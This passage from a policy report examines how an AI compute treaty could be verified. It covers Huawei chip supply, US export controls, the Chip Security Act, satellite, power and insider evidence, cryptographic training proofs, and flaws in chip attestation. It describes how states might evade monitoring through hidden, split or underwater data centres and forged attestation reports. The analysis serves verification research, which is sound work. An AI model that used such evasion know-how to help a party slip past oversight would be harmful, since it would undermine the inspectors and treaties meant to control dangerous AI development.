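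Inc. Russia reports that Huawei can't meet demand, and Huawei has raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips, equal to more than a tenth of the 1.5 million chips of all kinds that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. When a company already sells everything it can make, shutting out a competitor doesn't increase the company's output that year, but it does support higher prices, which can pay for expansion later.

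Memory may limit that expansion for some time. Epoch AI projects that production in 2028 using only Chinese-made memory would barely exceed Huawei's 2026 output. SMIC's yields matter too, but outsiders can only estimate them, and Huawei didn't disclose details of its production limits in September.

Chinese chipmakers still have no EUV machines. Huawei is trying to compensate with LogicFolding, which stacks logic circuits. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports Huawei's figure of a 53.5% increase in transistor density for a phone chip, not an AI chip. Hart puts the 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, at 60–70% of an H100's performance when running language models. Its throughput for low-precision arithmetic is about a seventh of the Nvidia B300's. Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting many chips, and says it will soon be able to link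 up to 100,000 in one cluster. Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train mainly on Nvidia hardware.

### The October 2022 controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The first stages of the feedback followed US controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that export controls led to a broad separation of US and Chinese supply chains. But four years after the 2022 controls, Huawei's expected output was less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's earlier progress also relied partly on foreign components, since its leading 2025 chip contained logic dies from TSMC and Korean memory.

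Huawei launched its Kirin 9000 phone chip in 2020, but US restrictions then cut off its supply, and the company didn't bring Kirin phones back to the market until August 2023. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Huawei has since shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the company came back "arguably stronger". The restrictions seem to have delayed Huawei by about three years and left it a more independent competitor. A similar recovery in AI chips may take longer, because their dies are much larger than those of phone chips, so defects ruin more of them.

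### The H20 and the H200

A better test of distrust came in 2025, when Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip it had designed for China to comply with US export controls. Transformer reports that proposed US legislation on chip tracking seems to have fueled the authorities' concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors.

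No law had required a tracking feature in the H20, so a proposal alone may have made Beijing suspicious. That supports the view that mandated features can drive buyers away. However, a government that wants companies to buy domestic chips has reason to raise doubts about foreign ones, and its questions don't show what the buyers thought.

In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the ban on the more powerful H200, agreeing to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the money going to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. In August it described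 its revenue from Chinese data centers as near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, with more memory. The approved chips would therefore have provided roughly as much computing power as all of Huawei's expected production for 2026. If Chinese companies had bought Huawei chips only because Nvidia's were banned, they should have rushed to buy the H200s, especially as Huawei couldn't fill their orders. The most plausible explanation for why they didn't is that Beijing was protecting its domestic market, although the 25% payment and the licensing process may also have deterred buyers.

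The H200 episode therefore counts against a simple version of the feedback, in which the bans alone create the demand for Huawei's chips. It also weakens the case for trying to restore American leverage by selling to China again, because a government that has decided to protect its chip industry may keep doing so even when it is offered better foreign chips.

### What China would have done anyway

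China's push for chip self-sufficiency began before the export controls of October 2022. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government will have put well over $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. The controls can't have started this program, but they may have increased its funding. They probably had a larger effect on Chinese technology companies, which had little commercial reason to choose slower domestic chips while they could get Nvidia's.

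Nobody has measured how much of Huawei's growth is due to the controls, but a rough calculation shows how much they could be speeding it up. Output has to grow about 1.9-fold a year to get from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to 12 million in 2030, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. If it would have grown 1.7-fold a year without the controls, it would have reached 12 million about 11 months later. At 1.4-fold a year, it would have reached 12 million almost four years later. A difference of four years would matter a great deal to Ansari's timeline, which has essentially no slack.

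Export controls could also slow rival chip industries. Without them, SMIC could have bought EUV machines and Huawei could have kept using TSMC, so Chinese companies might be making far more advanced chips today. But those chips would still have depended on foreign suppliers, so foreign countries could still have set conditions on them.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study warning that Chinese companies respond to export controls by designing American parts out of their products. Another study it cites found no harm to innovation at thirty firms, which weakens the claim that the controls seriously harm the companies that must obey them. It also cites a Brookings argument that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. If so, the controls also make verification harder, because a violator using more efficient methods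 needs fewer hidden chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering bans and tracking in separate bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales, and a revised version would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would leave legal exports in place but require a way to check that the chips had not ended up somewhere forbidden.

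Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The department could choose among site inspections, statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, and location checks based on signal delay. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion.

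The amended bill sets a slower timetable than the original. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the first deadline used to be 180 days. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger features, then up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the stronger features might not be mandatory until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would let owners prepare for them. The bill allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would be useful for a baseline inventory.

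In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that it doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It also doesn't cover chips in the United States. These limits would make the law less intrusive for foreign buyers, but they also mean it would do little to advance the tamper-resistant hardware a treaty might need.

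The amendment also addresses the risk that its requirements would help foreign chipmakers. The Commerce Department would assess foreign competitors every year and could waive the rules if, among other conditions, the rules unduly burdened US competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such features were available. A waiver might protect Nvidia's sales, but it would end the tracking requirement just when more buyers could get chips without tracking elsewhere.

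By November, the Senate's version of the defense bill contained the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and Match Acts, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had commented on some of these measures but not endorsed them. Support grew that month after news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. Congress was still considering the bills on December 3. That day, an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

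The bill's sponsors present tracking as an alternative to tighter export limits as well as a tool against smuggling. The bill's original text, Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), says security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

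Nvidia has since moved closer to the sponsors. In September it was still seeking changes to the bill, and both Nvidia and AMD argued that overly broad restrictions could speed up China's development of its own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Shortly before Huang's testimony in December, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to track the location of its chips. Beijing opposes the legislation. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its reaction to the plan to put the three measures in the defense bill.

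### Would a location check drive buyers away?

Trade groups quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say that mandatory tracking would hand more of the world market to Chinese competitors. A location check shouldn't have as strong an effect as a ban, though, because it leaves the buyer with a choice. Let $v_N$ be what an Nvidia chip is worth to a buyer after paying for it, $v_H$ the same for a Huawei chip, and $k$ the cost the buyer attaches to being tracked, including the fear of further restrictions. The buyer stays with Nvidia if

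$$v_N - k > v_H.$$

Under a ban, the buyer cannot get the Nvidia chip even if $v_N$ is far higher. With tracking, Nvidia loses only the buyers for whom $k$ exceeds its advantage.

For now, probably few buyers outside China could switch to Huawei chips. Huawei doesn't plan large exports of AI chips because it can't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức, though it may supply limited quantities to countries with urgent needs. A data-center company in Malaysia that disliked being tracked might therefore be unable to buy them. More buyers could switch if Chinese output grew as quickly as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario assumes. Nvidia's own tracking requirement should show sooner whether foreign cloud companies object to tracking enough to look for other suppliers.

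The size of $k$ also depends on the feature. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about the data it processes, while an off-switch could stop a customer's business. But buyers may see a location check as the first step toward an off-switch, particularly when the bill provides for stronger features later. A clear legal limit on what the manufacturer could add would reduce that fear. The amendment's language on kill switches would reduce it only partly, because Commerce would not have to require them but would not be barred from doing so.

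China differs because Beijing can reject tracked chips on its buyers' behalf. The H20 and H200 episodes suggest that it might do so even if the tracking feature were mild. Chinese developers still rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, where the owner can count the chips and cut off access. The proposed ban on remote access would end this arrangement and push those developers toward Huawei or smuggled hardware. For verification alone, equipment controls combined with tracked rentals therefore look better than a complete chip ban. But China would have more compute for AI development in the meantime, which could bring the dangerous capability closer and shorten $D$ instead of $C$.

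## Whether energy, facility and model evidence can replace chip evidence

If chipmaking spreads to countries outside an agreement, or if so many chips change hands unrecorded that inspectors no longer know who holds them, inspectors could still look for the buildings that house the chips and the electricity those buildings use. They could also talk to the people who work on AI and test the finished models.

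| Evidence | What it can reveal | Scale | Other state's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, generators, construction | About 10,000 H100-equivalents and up, if nobody hides the site | Not needed |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Same, but many other users look alike | Needed from its utilities |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that insiders know about | Depends on the number of insiders | Needed for the best versions |
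| Interviews | Contradictions between insiders' accounts | Depends on the number of insiders | Needed |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Not publicly known | Not needed |
| Model evaluations | What a declared or released model can do | Any size | Needed unless the model is public |
| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a declared computation happened as described | Small models so far | Needed |

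### Three sub-problems and where each breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever someone has enough computing capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape, which means making sure that nobody uses a monitored facility for a violation
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means getting every new chip into a monitored facility
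- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that are outside monitored facilities

They then look for the compute threshold at which each policy stops solving its sub-problem, which they call the policy's enforcement breaking point. As the threshold falls, smaller facilities become large enough for a violation, and some policies keep working at lower thresholds than others.

Preventing escape has no obvious threshold at which it stops working, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can cut the power to a whole building if monitoring fails. It gets more expensive as more facilities come under the rules. Chip tracking also works at any threshold in principle, although at a lower threshold thieves would need to steal fewer chips in transit. Control over fabs weakens as the threshold falls, because a small, simple fab might eventually make enough chips for a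 violation. But that fab would still be easier to find than the data center its chips went to, so the search for hidden capacity fails first.

These conclusions about the first two sub-problems are probably optimistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

Without chip tracking, the second sub-problem would have no solution. Hidden sites could keep receiving new chips, so inspectors would have to search for those sites permanently instead of once, when the agreement starts, and they would have no purchase records to guide the search.

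### What cooling equipment gives away

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes the building look unusual from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It needs large water-cooled chillers or a row of tall cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, but its building can be as small as 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is suspicious.

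Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 1 megawatt. These chillers are long metal boxes on the roof or the ground, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits in a 12-meter shipping container with no distinguishing features on the outside, cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

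Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is trying to hide them, and much less detectable below that. The satellite figure is based on a single 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection begins to fail. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the published ones.

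Inspectors need the program to reject other buildings as well as recognize data centers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, they would have 1,000 false leads to follow up.

Even if the limit stayed at 10 megawatts, that much power would support more computing every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the current ratio and would support about 23,000 at the projected one.

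### What outsiders have found so far

The Omaha estimate comes from Epoch AI's public catalogue of large AI data centers, which shows some of what researchers can do without secret sources. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers search published satellite images, permits and other documents for a location. They then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and use older images to work out when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. They use the amount of cooling equipment to help estimate the site's power use.

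Epoch AI's catalogue covers 15% of the world's AI compute. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. Clymer's program was still reliable at 10 megawatts, so a systematic search of satellite images should find much more than the catalogue includes.

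Satellite images are a useful check on the list of data centers a state declares, and they can expose a careless omission. But they show only the outside of a building, so they can't replace inspections or records of the chips inside.

### Electricity records

Data centers use roughly as much electricity at night as during the day, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a utility could search its records for large, steady loads. But it would find many, including smelters, paper mills and chip fabs. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, most of which probably do no AI work.

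Similar users at 1 megawatt include large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kilowatts they include millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone.

Electricity records work best when combined with satellite images, because a building with well-disguised cooling may still show suspicious electricity use. But the records depend on the monitored state's utilities providing honest data, so they are more useful for domestic regulation than against a hostile government. A state can also avoid them by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

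### Sites built to stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A site of 100,000 could exceed even the highest of the proposed limits, $10^{27}$ operations. A site of 10,000 would need more than three years to do that, but it could reach $10^{25}$ operations in 12 days.

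A state could also divide the chips among smaller sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each train one model together. Each data center draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 US homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a government could afford it. The possibility of splitting a run is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than data centers. Another reason is that more than 80% of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would visit many buildings that had no AI chips, including some that housed classified networks.

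MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic, arguing that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most of those chips are in giant data centers that would be hard to hide, but the plan relies on chip evidence to find the rest, using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The untracked 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be 300,000, enough for three of the largest hidden sites above. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group reports substantial uncertainty about its modeling of secret projects.

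One suggested hiding place is the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Undersea cables can easily carry the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and seawater would cool the chips. If a current carries the heat away, the rise in water temperature is roughly

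$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c\,v\,w\,h},$$

where $P$ is the heat released, $c$ the heat that warms a cubic meter of seawater by one degree, $v$ the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the site and $h$ the depth over which the water mixes. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, a current of only 0.17 meters per second keeps the rise to 0.3°C. That is within the sea's natural variation, so a thermal satellite would probably miss it. In a calm lake the rise could reach 2.4°C.

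Detecting the site by sound would be difficult too. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but transformers at wind farms and on offshore platforms hum at the same frequencies. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating sensor would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers of the site, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters.

Maintenance is a bigger problem for the builder. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and cleaning parts. Construction would also be easy to notice, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables and outsiders can track them. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a cheating state to prefer an underground site or one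 disguised as an ordinary industrial building. Their findings reduce the concern about sites at sea, but not about these easier alternatives.

### Insiders and spies

Some people have to know about a building, however well a state hides it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification. They consider satellite images only a supplement, because a determined state could evade them.

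In a formal whistleblower program, AI company employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, so they would know if any were false. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence them, and anonymity and financial rewards could encourage them to speak. In interviews, inspectors would look for contradictions between the accounts of employees who were trying to keep a secret. Both methods need little new technology, so governments could start them on short notice.

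Today's leading models have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of revealing the project, the chance of exposure is 94% with 287 insiders, 39% with 50 and 18% with 20. The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate for a secret AI project. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely.

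Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But intelligence agencies would struggle to detect training by intercepting communications, because the distinctive traffic between chips stays inside the cluster. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery could help confirm an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby. Other governments may also doubt an accusation if the accuser won't disclose its sources.

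These methods can expose a compliant state's secrets. According to a commentary at War on the Rocks, each additional assurance may reveal strategically valuable information, while limits on what inspectors can learn leave doubts about compliance. Restricting interviews to a few agreed questions, for example, protects trade secrets but makes it easier to prepare false answers.

Insiders and spies are the closest substitute for chip records, because they can expose a project whose hardware nobody has traced. They also strengthen other evidence, such as satellite imagery, because hiding a data center from satellites takes extra builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

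### What tests of a model can show

Model evaluations measure what an AI system can do, for instance whether it can help someone build a weapon. Anyone can test a publicly released model. If it performed far better than the agreement's compute limit should allow, that would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation, because the developer might have found a more efficient training method or learned from another company's model.

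Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation and some assurance that it has provided the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of the chip and checking that the code and weights match those the developer trained or deployed. This relies on the same chip security they doubt would hold against a determined state. The science of evaluations is also young, so even a properly run test of the right model may not measure the property that matters.

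Inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists. Its economic, scientific or military effects might eventually reveal it, but a state could keep it for internal use, such as further AI research. The harm might already have happened by the time outsiders noticed.

### Proving how a model was trained

Cryptographic proofs could provide much more detail about a declared model. Researchers have already produced zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, propose doing the same for training:

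1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, the model's starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results, and network taps hash the traffic between machines. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
3. An auditor picks a training step and some of its results at random. The developer repeats the step from saved weights and proves that the declared procedure produces those results.

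If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries, they will almost certainly detect a change to 1% or more of the entries. Each proof can also include a running total of the operations performed, so a run that exceeded its declared limit would fail the check.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, put the overhead at around 500,000 times the cost of training. The new design is much cheaper because it proves only random samples of the computation. Most of the remaining cost comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results, which slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%.

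The overhead for the full system has been calculated but not measured. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step in which a model learns from its errors, for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Existing systems prove inference or limited fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion parameters, using simplified arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the missing proof their riskiest milestone and say that failure could force them to redesign the whole protocol. Their estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept depends on progress on 13 open problems.

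Hardware faults are one of these, because a run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 undetected calculation errors, and a cheating developer could hide deliberate changes among them. The first version also excludes training across several sites, reinforcement learning, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Many leading AI systems use at least one of these methods, so "possible" in the title is best read as a claim that the design is promising.

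Even a finished version of these proofs would cover only declared training. Inspectors would also need to account for the developer's other chips, so the proofs can only supplement chip evidence.

### How long the other evidence would last

Energy and facility evidence weakens for the same reason as chip evidence, because a project that needs less compute also needs less electricity and cooling. It may weaken faster, because chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If the compute needed for a capability also falls threefold a year, the power needed falls 4.8-fold a year. A project that needs 100 megawatts today would then need 10 after about 18 months and 1 after about three years.

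That assumes the violator can get the newest chips. If governments tracked all new production, a secret project would have to use older, less efficient hardware, and its power needs would fall only threefold a year, reaching 10 megawatts in just over two years. Chip tracking therefore makes satellites more useful for finding hidden buildings.

The number of insiders should fall more slowly than the number of chips. A run on a tenth of the hardware needs fewer builders and technicians, but someone still has to design the training and prepare the data. Automation could change this by letting a few trusted people direct AI systems that do most of the research. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be needed as managers and maintenance staff. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state planning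 to cheat could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the plan.

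## The risks of rushing verification hardware

Because satellites, informants and model tests can't fully replace evidence from chips, governments may want verification features in chips as soon as possible. But a feature released too early could expose the models it monitors, or lead states to rely on evidence that a rival can forge. Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, the sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, accept some of this risk. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but write that early versions "may need to compromise on security". A 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, quoted by Ansari, says "more research is needed" to keep such features secure on chips that an adversary holds.

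### Flaws that a patch can't fix

A manufacturer can fix a flaw in firmware by signing a new version for owners to install, but a flaw in the circuits stays until the owner replaces the chip. Ansari notes that owners also can't update encryption methods built into hardware if someone breaks them. One of the off-switch designs he compares has the public keys for checking licenses hardwired into the chip. If someone stole a matching private key, the manufacturer could not replace the public key on chips it had already sold.

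Two cases from 2026 illustrate the difference. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed that a malicious cloud company could forge attestation reports from AMD servers without physical access to them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD, which had known since August 2025, issued firmware updates. University of Toronto researchers defeated a memory protection that Nvidia had recommended for a year against Rowhammer attacks. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that no patch was available. The attack affected four older workstation cards, not data-center chips, but it shows that a hardware weakness can be discovered years after the sale.

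Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, so replacing a million would cost about $30 billion, not counting installation or lost work.

### Forged reports and false assurance

States that trust a forged report may ask for fewer inspections, whereas they could ask for more if they knew they lacked good evidence. Ansari adds that a false sense of security can delay work on better methods.

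In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published a physical attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They forged an attestation report with nonsense contents that still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope, meaning that its product isn't designed to resist them. AMD took the same position and planned no mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence of the attack being used outside research. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another attack on both companies' protections that required physical access.

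These attacks matter for AI chips because a protected area on the server's main processor checks the H100's attestation reports. A weakness in Intel or AMD hardware can therefore undermine evidence about an Nvidia chip. In an article carried by Wombatech (2025), the security researcher HD Moore said buyers may not realize that physical attacks are out of scope. A company renting cloud servers may accept that exclusion if it trusts the cloud company's guards. Under a treaty, however, physical attacks matter most, because the suspected violator may own the building and employ the guards.

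An attestation protocol can also be weak even when the chip is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research at TU Dresden on a protocol that checks which software a machine runs but not where the machine is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. An internet standards group is now adding formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a protocol works as intended. An inspector would face a similar problem if a valid report from one machine could hide what another was doing.

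These researchers' results show that governments can't rely on existing commercial attestation against a rival state. None of them attacked a device built for a treaty, so we can't conclude that a hardened one would fail.

### Shared weaknesses and control of the keys

A common standard would put the same security design into millions of chips. For example, FlexHEG processors could require a firmware update every three months and block any chip that missed one. Someone who stole the signing keys might be able to change the rules on every chip or stop them all from working. A political dispute that halted the updates could also shut the chips down within three months. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely and destroy the chips, but missed updates could still shut them down.

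Immature hardware could also destroy chips by accident. If 0.1% of enclosures wrongly detected tampering each year and ruined the chip inside, a fleet of 10 million chips would lose 10,000 a year, worth about $300 million at the H100's 2025 price.

Leaks are another danger, because the guarantee processor handles everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. An attacker who took control of the processor might be able to copy model weights or customer data. Baker and colleagues would reduce this danger by monitoring only large-scale computing, using methods that keep the data confidential, and thoroughly vetting and restricting any device that reads the chips' traffic.

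People who legitimately hold the keys could also misuse them. Ansari cites warnings that oppressive officials could abuse chip registries, and that large AI companies could use compute rules to shut out academic and open-source researchers. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification without enforcement would give states no new coercive power, though it could give them more information.

### The Clipper chip

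In the 1990s, the US government tried to establish a security feature before alternatives became widespread. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that after AT&T announced a device for encrypting phone calls, the National Security Agency hurriedly designed a replacement that police could still wiretap. The replacement's Clipper chip encrypted each call and sent along an encrypted copy of the key, which only the government was supposed to be able to unlock. Two federal agencies each held part of the unlocking key, so neither could listen in alone.

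Using the Clipper chip was formally voluntary, but the government committed to buying large numbers of devices that used it, hoping that the market would follow (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015). Only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were positive, but the government still adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994.

A few months later, Blaze, who worked at AT&T's own research laboratory, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. The chip checked that copy, but the check had only 65,536 possible values, too few to stop users from getting around it. An expert panel had already reviewed the secret encryption algorithm and praised its strength, but the flaw was in the part meant to guarantee government access.

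Accounts differ on why the chip failed. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed anyway, because the government's database of keys was an attractive target and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that what mattered most was the industry's warning that the policy would limit the growth of US technology companies abroad. That explanation has the clearest parallel with AI chips, since a rushed feature could confirm foreign buyers' fears, like those Chinese authorities raised about the H20.

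Buyers of advanced AI chips would find it harder to refuse a bad feature than buyers did with the Clipper chip, which free software could replace. AI chip buyers have few alternatives for now. The Clipper chip's failure also did little damage because only AT&T made a full product with it. Removing a weak feature from every major AI chip would be far more expensive. A weak standard can last because chipmakers that already meet it have little commercial reason to pay for a stronger one.

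### Three tiers of adversary

Whether a feature is secure enough depends on who will attack it. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid fees or reporting rules. They would mostly exploit weak firmware or disguise their work, and existing tools such as secure boot can in principle stop them.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** could also attack some chips physically. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors planned for each block of the distributed off-switch leave enough room for defenses against this. A sealed enclosure can concentrate its defenses in one place.
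- **States** have laboratories that can open a chip and examine or alter its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, so Ansari worries more about a state putting a backdoor into an entire production run.

He concludes that cheating should cost the first two groups more than complying, and that tampering by a state should leave evidence inspectors can find. This standard is closer to how the International Atomic Energy Agency works than requiring hardware to resist every attack would be.

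Evidence of tampering can be enough because inspectors can check a random sample of chips. Suppose a state has a million declared H100s and any tampering leaves a visible mark. To exceed a limit of $10^{27}$ operations in 117 days, the state would have to tamper with 100,000 chips, and inspectors who examined 29 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At a limit of $10^{25}$, the state would need to tamper with only 1,000 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance of detection. At $10^{24}$, they would have to examine about 30,000.

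The calculation fails for attacks that leave no mark. Seals would not reveal a software attack such as the one on AMD's servers, and a state that found such a flaw by taking apart one chip could use it on all the others. Tamper evidence therefore lowers the standard for enclosures, but the firmware and protocols still have to be sound.

### Starting early without committing to a design

Waiting also has drawbacks, because the stock of chips without the feature grows every year and people discover some flaws only when they use a system. But governments can start testing a feature before they require it in every chip.

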